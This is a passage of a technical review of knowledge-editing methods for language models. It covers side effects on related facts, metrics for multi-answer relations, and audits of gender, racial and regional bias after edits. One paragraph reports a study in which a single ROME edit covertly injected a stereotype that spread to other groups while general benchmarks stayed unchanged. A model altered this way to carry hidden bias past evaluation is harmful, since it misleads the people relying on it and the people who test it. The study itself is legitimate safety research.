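An edit should change some linked facts, and Huang and colleagues test these separately from the facts that should stay the same. One of their edits corrects the creator of the manga *Attack on Titan* from Mathias Currat to Hajime Isayama. The creator's nationality should change from Swiss to Japanese, but the studios that animated the series should stay the same. Models edited with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit still placed the creator in Switzerland. The FACTPROP flip rate doesn't separate facts that should change from facts that shouldn't, so a few flips close to the update may be correct.

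### Popular answers

Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that facts with popular answers flipped more often than facts with rare ones in all four models, whether the update itself concerned a popular or a rare fact. They define popularity as the number of facts in the graph that have the same object, so a fact whose answer is "United States" is popular even if its subject is obscure.

The measure has some outside support: across 35,868 entities, it correlated with how often the name appears in Wikipedia (0.41) and with page views (0.26), both on logarithmic scales. But popularity may not cause the flips. Common answers occur more with certain relations, such as the country a city belongs to, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the relation itself may matter. A model may also get some of these questions right by guessing a common answer, and a small disturbance could easily change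 a guess.

There is less evidence that updates to popular facts do more harm. Zhang and colleagues report that such updates generally caused more flips, most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B. But in their later experiment on preventing damage, the average flip rate was 85.1% for ordinary updates to rare facts and 80.5% for ordinary updates to popular facts, with only ten updates in each group.

That experiment tested a remedy called PopAnchor. While the model learns the new fact, PopAnchor penalises changes in its answers to a small set of other questions, the anchors:

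L = L_update + 0.1 × Σ D(P‖P′)

L_update is the ordinary training loss, and D is the KL divergence between the original and updated models' answers to each anchor. The table gives flip rates in per cent for Qwen3.5-9B with 100 anchors.

| Anchors | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 76.3 | 74.6 |
| Random | 82.0 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 71.9 |
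| Rare answers | 92.5 | 72.1 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.2 |
| Popular answers | 81.1 | 66.1 | 69.5 | 63.4 | 63.9 |

Popular anchors gave the lowest average flip rate, but it was still 68.0%. Rare anchors also did better than random ones on average, which would not be expected if only popularity mattered. The flip rate without anchors is much higher here than the 52% for the same model in the main analysis, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

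Zhang and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, using LoRA matrices that changed the attention layers. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change feed-forward layers instead, and the flip rates are unlikely to carry over to single edits with those methods. Chen and colleagues used different questions, but they found locality scores between 95% and 97% for single ROME edits on all three models they tested. Facts with popular answers may still be the most vulnerable under other editors, but that needs a separate test.

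### Shared words in names

An update about Apple Inc. might damage what a model knows about Apple Corps, the Beatles' company, just because the names are alike. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues compared the name of each updated entity with the name of the entity in the test question. Their score is based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, and identical names score 1.

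| Name similarity | Pairs | Share of pairs (%) | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 38,277 | 27.5 | 35.1 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 86,814 | 62.5 | 35.6 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 12,759 | 9.2 | 39.2 |
| 0.8 or above | 1,129 | 0.8 | 63.5 |

Pairs with very similar names had a much higher flip rate, but they account for only about 1.4% of all flips, so name similarity cannot explain most of the damage.

Zhang and colleagues also point to the low overall correlation between name similarity and flipping, which was 0.05. This is weak evidence that similar names don't make flipping more likely. If the 0.8% of pairs with the most similar names flip 63.5% of the time and the rest about 36%, the correlation is still only about 0.05, because so few pairs have highly similar names. A better check compared facts at the same distance from the same update. The average correlation across 588 such groups was almost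 exactly zero, but highly similar names were rare in these groups too, so the check could easily have missed an effect limited to them. The highest similarity category also includes identical names, so some of its pairs may be two facts about the same entity.

Character similarity is a poor measure of shared words. "Iran" and "Iraq" share no word but score 0.75, slightly higher than the score of about 0.7 for "John Adams" and "John Hamm", which share a first name. Both pairs fall in the same row of the table.

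Very few experiments isolate a shared first name, surname or token. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) comes closest, with 50 entities that had some form of the name John and different surnames. It concerns memory-based editors that find the right edit by comparing vectors. When the vectors were compared by dot product, a common measure, the scores for different Johns overlapped heavily with those for exact matches, so a lookup could retrieve an edit about the wrong person. Cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, separated them much better. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2024) reports a related problem in which an unrelated prompt that shares many words with an edit can be closer to it than a paraphrase is.

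For editors that change weights, the available evidence is indirect. A ROME edit can affect another subject if the two have similar keys, so *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the keys that LLaMA-2 produces for different names. Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant had similar keys although their names have no word in common. Shuffling the tokens within a subject's name reduced the similarity to the original key to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of random keys. Sharing tokens is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for similar keys. A shared surname might be riskier than a shared first name, since ROME takes its key from the last token of the name. None of these studies tested this by editing a fact about one person and then asking about others with the same surname.

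### Distance inside the model

The Jordan and Bryant example suggests that closeness inside the model may matter more than closeness in a graph of facts. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in GPT-2 XL. The researchers took 30,319 triples from a large knowledge graph and built a second graph that links triples with similar embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the model. Their method, Graphical Impact Evaluation, measures how the triples' perplexity changes at different distances in the second graph.

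The table shows the average change in perplexity after one edit, for one of the two ways they chose the facts to edit.

| Editor | Knowledge graph, 1 link | Knowledge graph, unconnected | Similarity graph, 1 link | Similarity graph, unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.8 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | −2.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| MEND | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| ROME | −2.2 | 4.7 | 1.1 | −1.0 |

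All four editors damaged unconnected facts more than direct neighbours in the knowledge graph, but damaged neighbours more in the similarity graph. Facts that look distant to a person can therefore be close to the edit inside the model. The pattern did not hold consistently in the other tests. After 50 ROME edits, for example, perplexity rose by 82 for neighbours in the similarity graph and by 90 for unconnected facts. Most of the differences after one edit are small, and Wang and colleagues give no margins of error.

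They also report that only a few triples changed strongly after a single edit. This is partly because they count a change as strong only if it is more than two standard deviations above the mean. If the changes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of triples would qualify, however small the changes were. In their summary, they give a much higher figure, 16.51% of unrelated facts severely affected, but don't show how they calculated it.

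Their remedy, Selective Impact Revision, uses MEMIT to write a few of the affected facts back into the model. They report that it reduced the side effects by 54.75% compared with the best existing editor. Restoring five facts worked better than restoring ten, which slightly raised overall perplexity. In one example, a fact outside the five stayed wrong. Part of the improvement comes directly from repairing the selected facts, so a stricter test would use facts that played no part in the selection.

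### Telling spillover from general damage

If an edit damages the whole model, facts on all three routes will change along with everything else. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues tested each updated model on 50 unrelated questions, but they do not report the scores. Their other results suggest that much of the damage was general. After a batch of 100 CounterFact updates without anchors, Qwen3.5-9B got 89.9% of the test facts wrong, although it had known them before and they shared no entity with the updates. Gemma got 76.5% wrong on the same benchmark, but only 9.3% on another.

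The anchor experiment points to the same conclusion. Protecting the anchors reduced flips among facts that had a path to the updated facts, even though the anchors themselves had none. Some flips may also be changes of style, because the scoring required an exact match with an accepted answer.

One way to estimate the effect of a link is to use distant facts as the baseline. Without anchors, 93.9% of facts flipped at one link and 74.6% at five, a difference of 19 points. That understates the effect of a direct link, since the general damage left few facts to flip. If the two causes act independently, a direct link flipped about three-quarters of the facts that would otherwise have survived:

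(93.9 − 74.6) / (100 − 74.6) ≈ 0.76

Between two links and five, however, the rate fell by only five points, so there is little sign that errors travel along longer chains.

If an edit's new object is Lyon, a model that then names Lyon as the capital of Spain is probably repeating that object, while one that gives an unrelated word may simply be damaged. Anand's control, random noise of the same size as the edit, would also help here. If the noise flips as many neighbouring facts as the edit does, the links between facts don't explain the flips. In either comparison, the near and distant facts need equally popular answers, because popular answers flip more often at any distance.

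## Tests on the edited subject's other facts and on questions with several right answers

If an edit changes Lionel Messi's sport from football to basketball, the model should still give his nationality as Argentine. Neighbourhood prompts cannot check this because they are about other subjects. Some tests therefore use questions about the edited subject itself. These cover its other relations, such as nationality, and relations with several correct objects, such as a person's siblings or occupations.

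### One key for many facts

Other facts about the edited subject are especially vulnerable to damage because the model retrieves them with the same key. A left-to-right model computes this key at the last token of the subject's name, before it processes the words that follow, so "Lionel Messi plays the sport of" and "Lionel Messi is a citizen of" produce the same key. The edited layer therefore gives the same output for both prompts. An edit that changes this output to produce "basketball" also changes whatever it contributed to the answer "Argentina".

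If the relation comes before the subject, as in "The country of citizenship of Lionel Messi is", the key can vary with the question. But ROME averages its key over random openings, so the edit can still affect the answers to those questions.

The usual safeguards do little to protect the edited subject's other facts. ROME's matrix C and AlphaEdit's projection preserve the outputs for other keys, but the output for Messi's own key must change for the edit to work. The new output could still, in principle, carry both the new sport and all his old facts, because later layers select which information about Messi to use.

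### Other attributes after a single edit

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, measured "other attribution" on GPT-J. This score is the share of predictions about the edited subject's other attributes that stay the same after one edit. The table shows it next to their ordinary locality scores on CounterFact, both in per cent.

| Editor | Subject's other attributes | CounterFact locality |
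|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12.9 | 1.0 |
| MEND | 73.5 | 93.8 |
| ROME | 78.9 | 93.6 |
| MEMIT | 86.8 | 97.2 |
| IKE | 84.1 | 35.6 |
| T-Patcher | 91.5 | 8.4 |
| SERAC | 99.5 | 98.9 |

ROME changed about a fifth of the subject's other attributes on this test, and fine-tuning changed nearly all of them, so Yao and colleagues are too generous in concluding that current editors excel at it and change only the target attribute. Hsueh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey, but they reuse these figures, so their table is not independent confirmation.

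The two columns use different questions, but some of the gaps are large. ROME and MEMIT did more harm to the edited subject than to its neighbours, as expected from the shared key. IKE and T-Patcher did more harm to the neighbours, probably because their edits leak into questions that share the relation. SERAC's score is near-perfect partly because its classifier rarely applies an edit. When a question used another name for the subject, SERAC gave the new answer only 17.8% of the time. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) treats locality scores as invalid when edit success is low.

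Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, found far more damage. The relation specificity test in their benchmark, RippleEdits, covers facts about the subject that the edit should not affect. They counted only successful edits and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. On GPT-J, with edits to randomly chosen facts, ROME preserved 39.4% of these answers and MEMIT 39.9%, about half of their scores in the earlier test. Different scoring probably explains much of the gap. Yao and colleagues counted unchanged predictions, including any that were wrong from the start, while Cohen and colleagues had the model generate up to 20 tokens and checked them for the correct answer.

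A third measure is the probability a model assigns to a particular fact. In *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) edited pairs of facts whose subjects are linked by a third fact. In their example, one edit changes the language of *Hamlet* and the next changes the language Shakespeare wrote in. Neither should affect the connecting fact, that *Hamlet* is his notable work. On GPT-J, the second edit cut the probability of the connecting fact by 81% with ROME, 65% with MEMIT and 43% with MEND.

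### A newer model and a test of the explanation

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended these tests to LLaMA-3 8B and AlphaEdit in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*. They built FINE-KED, a set of 3,085 edits, each paired with one other fact about the same subject. A language model rated how similar the two relations were. For example, a country's capital and head of state are similar relations, while a person's children and awards are dissimilar. The table shows the percentage of these other facts for which LLaMA-3's most probable answer after the edit was still the original object. DiKE is the team's own editor.

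| Editor | All facts | Dissimilar relations | Similar relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 81.1 | 81.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 62.8 | 69.4 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 65.2 | 71.5 | 54.7 |
| ROME | 53.0 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| MEMIT | 61.5 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 65.6 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| DiKE | 70.6 | 72.7 | 72.4 |

Fine-tuning and MEND did much more harm when the relations were similar. Similarity mattered less for ROME and hardly at all for MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The MEMIT and AlphaEdit results fit the shared-key explanation, since an edit that overwrites what the model holds about the subject as a whole would put every relation at risk.

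DiKE tests the explanation more directly. It trains a small network to split the subject's internal representation into a part that concerns the edited relation and a part that holds everything else. It then changes the first part and penalises changes to the second. On LLaMA-3, DiKE scored about 10 points below the unedited model, compared with 19 for MEMIT and 28 for ROME. Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. They made ROME preserve three of the subject's other facts while it searched for the new value, which raised ROME's score from 53.0% to 62.3%. Neither remedy fully removed the damage, so either the separation is incomplete or the shared representation is only part of the cause.

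Some of the errors repeat the new object. After an edit that made "Amsterdam" the head of government of Oman, the model edited with ROME also gave Amsterdam as Oman's capital. That edit is nonsense, as are others in the set, such as one that gives a man's place of burial as "United States Assistant Attorney General". Edits with a sensible object might do less harm.

A shared key also causes problems when someone edits several facts about one subject, because each key can have only one output. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) calls this same-subject editing and warns that it can disturb related facts. Zhang and colleagues edited up to eight facts per subject, and ROME's results worsened sharply as the number grew.

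### Editing an answer away and back

Questions with several right answers need a different kind of test, because a model that used to name one of a person's siblings and now names another has made no mistake. Edits to relations with several correct objects are also easy to specify badly. *SetKE* (2025) gives the example of the Roman Empire, which existed in Europe and Asia. To replace Europe with Africa, it recommends editing the whole set to Africa and Asia, rather than editing only Europe and leaving Asia unprotected.

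Li and colleagues designed a test called Round-Edit for such relations. It makes two edits in a row. The first replaces one correct object with a different one, and the second puts the correct object back:

(s, r, o₁ → o*), then (s, r, o* → o₁)

After one edit changes a fact and a second changes it back, the model should behave as it did at the start. Single edits are harder to judge because nobody knows what probabilities the remaining correct answers should have.

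The distortion score compares the probabilities of all the correct objects before and after the two edits. The tester first rescales each set of probabilities to add up to 1, which gives P and Q, and then computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

D is zero if the proportions are unchanged. A second measure, the ignore rate, is the share of the other correct objects whose probability has fallen. It uses the probabilities before rescaling. The failure rate is the share of cases in which the ignore rate exceeds one half.

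Suppose a woman is a singer, an actor and a writer, and the round trip replaces "singer" and then restores it.

| Occupation | Probability before | Probability after | Share before (P) | Share after (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | 20% | 72% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Actor | 12% | 9% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Writer | 8% | 9% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With natural logarithms, D is about 0.052, or 5.2 on the 0–100 scale that the published scores seem to use. "Actor" became less probable and "writer" slightly more probable, so the ignore rate is 50%. The case does not count as a failure because the rate is not above 50%.

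The next table gives results for GPT-J on the harder of two sets, where the edited object has little in common with the other correct answers. Hsueh and colleagues added the IKE and SERAC results. "Multi-label" is a remedy from Li and colleagues that gives MEMIT three correct objects as targets instead of one.

| Editor | Edit success (%) | Distortion | Ignore rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 16.1 | 97.5 |
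| MEND | 99.1 | 14.4 | 87.6 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 14.0 | 79.0 |
| MEMIT | 99.7 | 13.5 | 72.0 |
| IKE | 100 | 13.4 | 73.5 |
| SERAC | 50.1 | 3.8 | 99.6 |
| MEMIT, multi-label | 80.3 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

On the easier set, where the objects are closer in meaning, MEMIT's distortion fell to 6.4 and its ignore rate to 56.9%.

Li and colleagues describe the results as potentially irreversible damage to the model's knowledge. IKE's scores cast doubt on this because they are almost the same as MEMIT's, even though IKE changes no weights. Removing the new fact from the prompt restores the original model. Much of the distortion may come from making one answer very probable, which leaves less probability for the others. A model that gives "singer" a very high probability may still list all three occupations if asked, but Round-Edit does not test this.

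The ignore rate is also hard to interpret alone, because it counts a tiny fall in probability the same as a large one. If an editor made small random changes to the probabilities, about half of the other answers would count as ignored. SERAC ignored almost every answer by this measure, even though its distortion was low.

Multi-label editing nearly eliminated the problem, but it reduced edit success on GPT-J from 99.7% to 80.3%. It also requires a list of correct answers, and training on that list directly raises the probabilities the test measures.

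### Adding a new correct answer

Often an edit is meant to add an answer without removing any. When Apple releases a new phone, the older ones are still Apple products. *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models* (Ma, Ling and colleagues, 2024) introduces the PEAK benchmark for this case. Its two parts contain 1,962 invented additions and 993 real ones from after 2021. Each question comes with about ten correct answers and twenty false ones. Before the edit, the model assigns every correct answer a higher probability than every false one.

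PEAK combines changes in ranking with changes in probability. Its forgetting score is

AFF = 1 − (1 − R) × min(1, C)

R is the weighted share of the old correct answers that are now less probable than the top false answer. C is the average probability of the old correct answers after the edit, divided by their average before it. If two of ten correct answers become less probable than the top false answer and the average probability halves, R is about 0.2, C is 0.5 and AFF is 0.6. A matching noise score, ANF, rises when false answers gain probability or become more probable than correct ones.

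Even an ideal addition can produce some "forgetting" on this measure. If ten answers each have a probability of 10% and an eleventh is added with equal probability, each old answer falls to 9.1% and AFF is 0.09. Ma and colleagues report far higher scores for LLaMA-2 7B on the invented additions, with false answers closely related to the new object.

| Editor | Forgetting (%) | Noise (%) | Forgetting with APP (%) | Noise with APP (%) |
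|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 74.5 | 60.6 | 68.4 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 35.4 | 33.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| ROME | 93.1 | 82.5 | 43.1 | 20.1 |
| MEMIT | 94.3 | 84.1 | 38.8 | 17.4 |

ROME and MEMIT did worst on this test, although both scored above 92% on ordinary locality. MEND did best but scored only 47.5% on ordinary locality. In Round-Edit, MEND ranked behind ROME and MEMIT, so the two tests give different rankings of how well these editors protect the other correct answers.

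Adding real facts did less harm than adding invented ones. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, forgetting was 87.4% for invented facts and 57.7% for real ones. Some of the noise may also come from errors in the benchmark. Its list of false answers for an edit that adds China to the host countries of the Winter Olympics includes Japan and Russia, which have both hosted the Games.

The remedy, APP (Appending via Preservation and Prevention), adds three penalties to the editor's usual objective:

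L = L_edit + αL₁ + βL₂ + γL₃

L₁ is positive when the probability of a correct answer does not exceed that of a false one by a set margin. L₂ penalises falls in the probability of correct answers, and L₃ penalises rises in the probability of false ones. α, β and γ are the weights of the three terms. Removing L₁ weakened the method most.

With MEMIT, APP reduced forgetting by 55 points and noise by 67, while paraphrase generalisation fell only from 99.1% to 96.5%. APP was given the correct answers and the same related false answers that the test used. It also reduced MEMIT's noise score from 53.6% to 11.7% on unrelated false answers that it had not been given.

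Ma and colleagues also gave plain MEMIT all the correct answers as targets, which reduced forgetting to 48.1% and noise to 66.7%. This alone produced about 83% of APP's improvement in forgetting, but only 26% of its improvement in noise. In practice, an editor would need a fairly complete list of correct answers and some plausible false ones, though Ma and colleagues found that even a few of each helped.

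### When another attribute should change

If Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league and country of residence should change too, but his mother should stay the same. To separate these two kinds of facts, Cohen and colleagues wrote rules for 54 relations, listing the other relations that depend on each one. Changing someone's mother can also change their siblings, aunts and uncles, so the relation specificity test excludes questions about those relatives after such an edit.

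They checked 200 test questions by hand and judged all of them sound, but this meant only that the subject, relation and object were of compatible types, not that the old answer should still be correct after the edit.

FINE-KED has no such rules. Zhang and colleagues treat a fact as independent of the edit if its relation and object differ from the edited ones, but such facts are not always clearly independent. One edit changes the birthplace of the Ghanaian footballer Christian Atsu to Klara Church Parish in Stockholm. The benchmark's correct answer for his citizenship is still "Ghana", although "Sweden" would be a reasonable inference. The model edited with AlphaEdit answered "Germany", which follows from neither the old facts nor the new one. Oman's capital is a clearer test, since it does not depend on who leads the government.

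Changes that reasonably follow from the new fact are unlikely to explain most of the damage. Cohen and colleagues also left the model unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". If the new fact justified changing other answers about the subject, those answers could change in this setting too. With popular subjects, the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA kept 78.0% of its answers about the subject's other facts when the new fact was in the prompt and 20.6% after a ROME edit.

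## Audits of gender, racial and geographic bias

The tests described so far count every wrong answer equally, whoever it is about. An edit could therefore have a good locality score even if most of the errors it causes are about people from one part of the world. To look for such differences, researchers group the answers by the subject's race, gender or region.

Most of the evidence comes from *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SeeSaw-CF, a set of 3,516 edits to facts about people. Each edit changes a person's field of work, native language, citizenship, place of birth or gender. The set has 734,620 short prompts for the model to complete and 27,010 that call for a longer description. The race and region labels are based on the ethnic groups listed in Wikidata, a public database.

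The team edited GPT-J with constrained fine-tuning, MEND and MEMIT. They also used MEMIT on LLaMA-2 7B, Mistral-7B and the instruction-tuned versions of both. They define their measurements for a single edit but report editing times per 900 edits, so it is unclear whether they edited the facts one at a time or in batches.

### Confidence about other people

The first test measures how an edit to one person affects the same property of other people. Unlike neighbourhood prompts, its questions are about people for whom the new object is correct, up to 100 men and 100 women per edit. With o as the old object and o* as the new one, the change in confidence is

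D = [P′(o*) − P′(o)] − [P(o*) − P(o)]

where P and P′ are the probabilities before and after the edit. A negative D means that the right answer has lost some of its lead.

One edit changes the native language of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English. One test prompt is "The mother tongue of Barack Obama is", and the correct answer is English. Suppose the unedited model assigns 70% to English and 2% to Dutch, a lead of 68 points. If the edited model assigns 61% and 5%, the lead is 56 points and D is −0.12, although the model still answers "English". The measured changes were smaller on average. Across all Black test subjects, language edits to GPT-J gave a mean D of −0.04 with MEMIT and −0.02 with fine-tuning.

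The table shows the mean D for GPT-J by the region of the test subjects' ethnic group.

| Edited property | Editor | North America | Western Europe | East Asia | Africa | Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Fine-tuning | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Citizenship | MEND | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.28 | −0.20 | 0.06 |
| Citizenship | MEMIT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
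| Birthplace | Fine-tuning | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.05 | – |
| Birthplace | MEND | −0.15 | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.09 | – |
| Birthplace | MEMIT | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.04 | – |
| Language | Fine-tuning | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Language | MEND | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Language | MEMIT | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.07 |

The largest losses followed MEND's citizenship edits, which reduced the correct answer's lead by 28 points for East Asian subjects and 20 for African subjects, but only 2 for North American subjects. After birthplace edits, by contrast, the losses were largest for North American and Western European subjects with both fine-tuning and MEND, and were not statistically significant for East Asian and African subjects.

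These regional averages may also depend on a few countries. Of the 90 citizenship values in the dataset, 77 are European, six are Asian and two are African, so an unusual result for one African country could greatly shift the African average.

Gender made little difference. On GPT-J, mean D for men was within 1.3 points of mean D for women for every editor and property.

A positive D can also be a sign of damage. If an edit makes the new object more probable for many subjects, D rises because the new object is the correct answer for the test subjects. This probably explains why MEND's gender edits raised D by about 0.9 for every racial group. A model that answered "male" for everyone after a female-to-male edit would score very well on this test, because all the test subjects are men. The paper's discussion states that gender edits significantly reduced confidence for Asian, Black, Latine,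 Middle Eastern and African subjects, but its GPT-J results by race show gains for every group tested.

The paper also prints some of the MEMIT results for GPT-J twice, with opposite signs. The positive values in the table above are more likely to be right, since they agree with the breakdown by race and the paper's count of losses. If so, MEMIT's citizenship edits did not reduce GPT-J's confidence about East Asian or African subjects.

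On the four newer models, MEMIT changed most group averages by less than one percentage point. With so many prompts, even such small differences can be statistically significant. Across all five models and every property with data, MEMIT caused significant losses for Middle Eastern subjects in 7 of 16 comparisons. The figures were 8 of 25 each for North American and Western European subjects, 4 of 15 for African subjects and 2 of 21 for East Asian subjects.

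Halevy and colleagues conclude that edited models become less confident about Asian and African subjects in particular. Their results support this for MEND's citizenship edits to GPT-J, but not in general. The evidence for Middle Eastern subjects is more consistent, because MEMIT's language edits reduced confidence about them in all five models, though by less than one point in all but GPT-J.

### Gender, citizenship and field of work

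SeeSaw-CF also tests whether editing one property of a person changes the model's answers about that person's other properties. Accuracy fell most on field of work. Before editing, GPT-J ranked the correct field first for 24% of the people in the gender tests. Editing those people's gender lowered this to 17% with fine-tuning, 7% with MEMIT and 2% with MEND.

Halevy and colleagues interpret these losses as evidence of strong gender and nationality biases. But editing any fact about a person can damage other facts about them, because those facts share a key. Editing birthplace with MEMIT lowered accuracy on field of work from 22% to 12%, and editing field of work lowered accuracy on citizenship from 28% to 20%. Evidence of gender bias would require a pattern in the wrong answers, such as models calling scientists artists after an edit changes their gender to female. The published accuracies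 do not show which wrong fields the models chose.

### Descriptions written after an edit

In the second main test, the edited model generates free text about the person from a prompt such as "Arthur Leonard Schawlow was". Three annotators in the United States compared 252 pairs of texts that GPT-J generated before and after MEMIT edits. They scored each pair for sexism, racism, xenophobia, classism, a focus on Britain or America, invented religious content and invented conservative politics. A score of −1 meant the flaw was more present before the edit, 1 meant it was more present afterwards, and 0 meant there was no difference.

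After gender edits, the average sexism score was 0.51. Citizenship edits raised xenophobia (0.17), religious content (0.08), racism (0.06) and classism (0.05). All these increases were statistically significant. Edits to field of work did not significantly increase any of the flaws.

Some of the texts were both false and offensive. When an edit changed the physicist Schawlow's gender to female, the model described him as "a female cat". After an edit that made the French mathematician Michel Chasles stateless, the model described him as a legal concept that emerged after the Holocaust. Halevy and colleagues warn that models could write dehumanising text about transgender women, whose recorded gender would need to be changed to female.

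Most of the gender edits changed a man into a woman, which makes the sexism score hard to interpret. The annotators' definition of sexism included linking women with certain professions and overemphasising their family lives. A text about a man will rarely do either, so the score would rise even if the edit only exposed how GPT-J already wrote about women. Most of the citizenship edits likewise changed a European's citizenship to that of an Asian, Middle Eastern or African country. Comparing the edited texts with the unedited model's descriptions of real women, or of real people from those countries, would show how much of the bias was new. The text that turned Schawlow into a cat is better evidence of damage, because the way GPT-J already wrote about women does not explain it.

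The team also had GPT-3.5 rate 59,520 pairs, using somewhat different definitions. For MEMIT, xenophobia again rose, by 0.19, but sexism rose by only 0.005, and the focus on Britain and America fell by 0.09. This larger sample covers edits to many properties, so the results don't contradict the human ratings of gender edits, but they suggest that a typical CounterFact edit has little effect on sexism. The researchers excluded MEND from these tests because its edits often produced incoherent text.

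### Bias after an edit that inserts a stereotype

A deliberately biased edit can affect answers about other groups. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, tested the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3 8B on questions about people. Their bias score is the percentage of answers other than "unknown", which counts as the unbiased answer. After a single ROME edit that inserted a gender stereotype, the score rose from 63.8 to 86.4 on questions about gender, from 29.6 to 51.1 on race and from 59.9 to 76.0 on sexual orientation. It hardly changed on disability. These are averages over five such edits, each tested separately, with standard deviations of about 5 to 12 points. Accuracy on four general benchmarks stayed almost the same, so they would not have revealed the change.

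Chen and colleagues' score reflects how often a model guesses as well as how prejudiced it is. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) describes a different score, the original one for BBQ, the question set they used. That score ignores "unknown" answers, counts each stereotyped answer as 1 and each other answer as −1, and takes the average. If an edited model said "unknown" less often but split its guesses evenly between stereotyped and other answers, Chen and colleagues' score would rise while the original score would stay at zero. Such a model would be worse, because it would guess someone's race without evidence more often, but it might not be more prejudiced against any one group.

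Chen and colleagues did not test ordinary fact edits for bias, so their result does not show that correcting the location of a company's headquarters would have a similar effect.

### Why some groups might lose more

A model might lose more knowledge about some groups because it knew less about them to begin with. Halevy and colleagues found that MEND edits left a model's answers about North Americans' citizenship intact, whatever their race. They suggest a similar explanation, that more training data from the region had made those facts more secure.

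Other studies do find regional gaps in unedited models. *ListQA* (2026) reports that models recalled facts about Africa and Asia least well, across every model family and size tested. All the models in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) checked statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South. But the gap depends on the task. In *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), which tested knowledge of times and places, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 did best on questions involving African countries.

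Starting confidence could also affect D through arithmetic alone. Suppose an edit lowers the log-odds of every right answer by 1. An answer that had a probability of 50% falls to 27%, while one at 95% falls only to 87% and one at 5% falls to 2%. The same change in log-odds therefore lowers the probability most where the model was moderately sure. Halevy and colleagues report the change for each group but not the starting probability, so their results cannot show whether the edits disturbed some groups more or whether the groups merely started with different probabilities.

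The birthplace results suggest that weak knowledge is not the whole explanation. If the model knew less about East Asian and African people in general, birthplace edits should also have caused larger losses for these groups, but the losses were smaller.

Editing can also damage some facts more than others even when the model was equally accurate on them beforehand. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial facts until they answered about 99% correctly, then edited the models with ROME. The models kept over 99% of the facts that shared the edited relation, but only 17–57% of those that shared the edited subject. Damage was also more likely where the vectors for possible answers lay close together. This crowding could make some nationalities easier to confuse than others, though nobody has tested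 this by demographic group. The experiment supports the general point that damage can be uneven, but it explains the SeeSaw-CF results less well, because those losses were among facts that shared the edited relation.

Another possibility is that names from some regions appear less often in training text. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which models made more errors about less popular subjects. Fame and region are hard to separate, because the effect of fame may vary by region. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) tested models on reconstructing scholars' lists of co-authors. For one model, Llama 4 Scout, the advantage of highly cited scholars over little-cited ones was greatest in East and Southeast Asia.

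SeeSaw-CF does not match its test subjects by fame, and its published results do not report how often their names occur. Zhang and colleagues found in their FACTPROP tests that facts with popular answers changed more often, so popular answers may have the opposite effect from popular names. Separating the effect of rare names from that of weak knowledge would require comparing people from different regions whose names are equally common and about whom the model answers questions equally well.

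The remaining explanation is that editing undoes earlier training against bias. The SeeSaw-CF experiments partly test this, because they include base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. If editing mainly undid such training, the tuned versions should have lost more. Across race, region and gender, the tuned LLaMA-2 had fewer significant losses than the base version (10 against 17), while the tuned Mistral had slightly more (22 against 19). The largest losses were in GPT-J, a base model with no such training to undo. The confidence results therefore don't require this explanation, and it cannot account for the descriptions, which also came from GPT-J. It could still explain Chen and colleagues' result, since all their models had been through safety training.

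### Newer models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the SeeSaw-CF audit on models released in 2025 or 2026. The newest models in the original study date from 2023, and the study did not include ROME or AlphaEdit.

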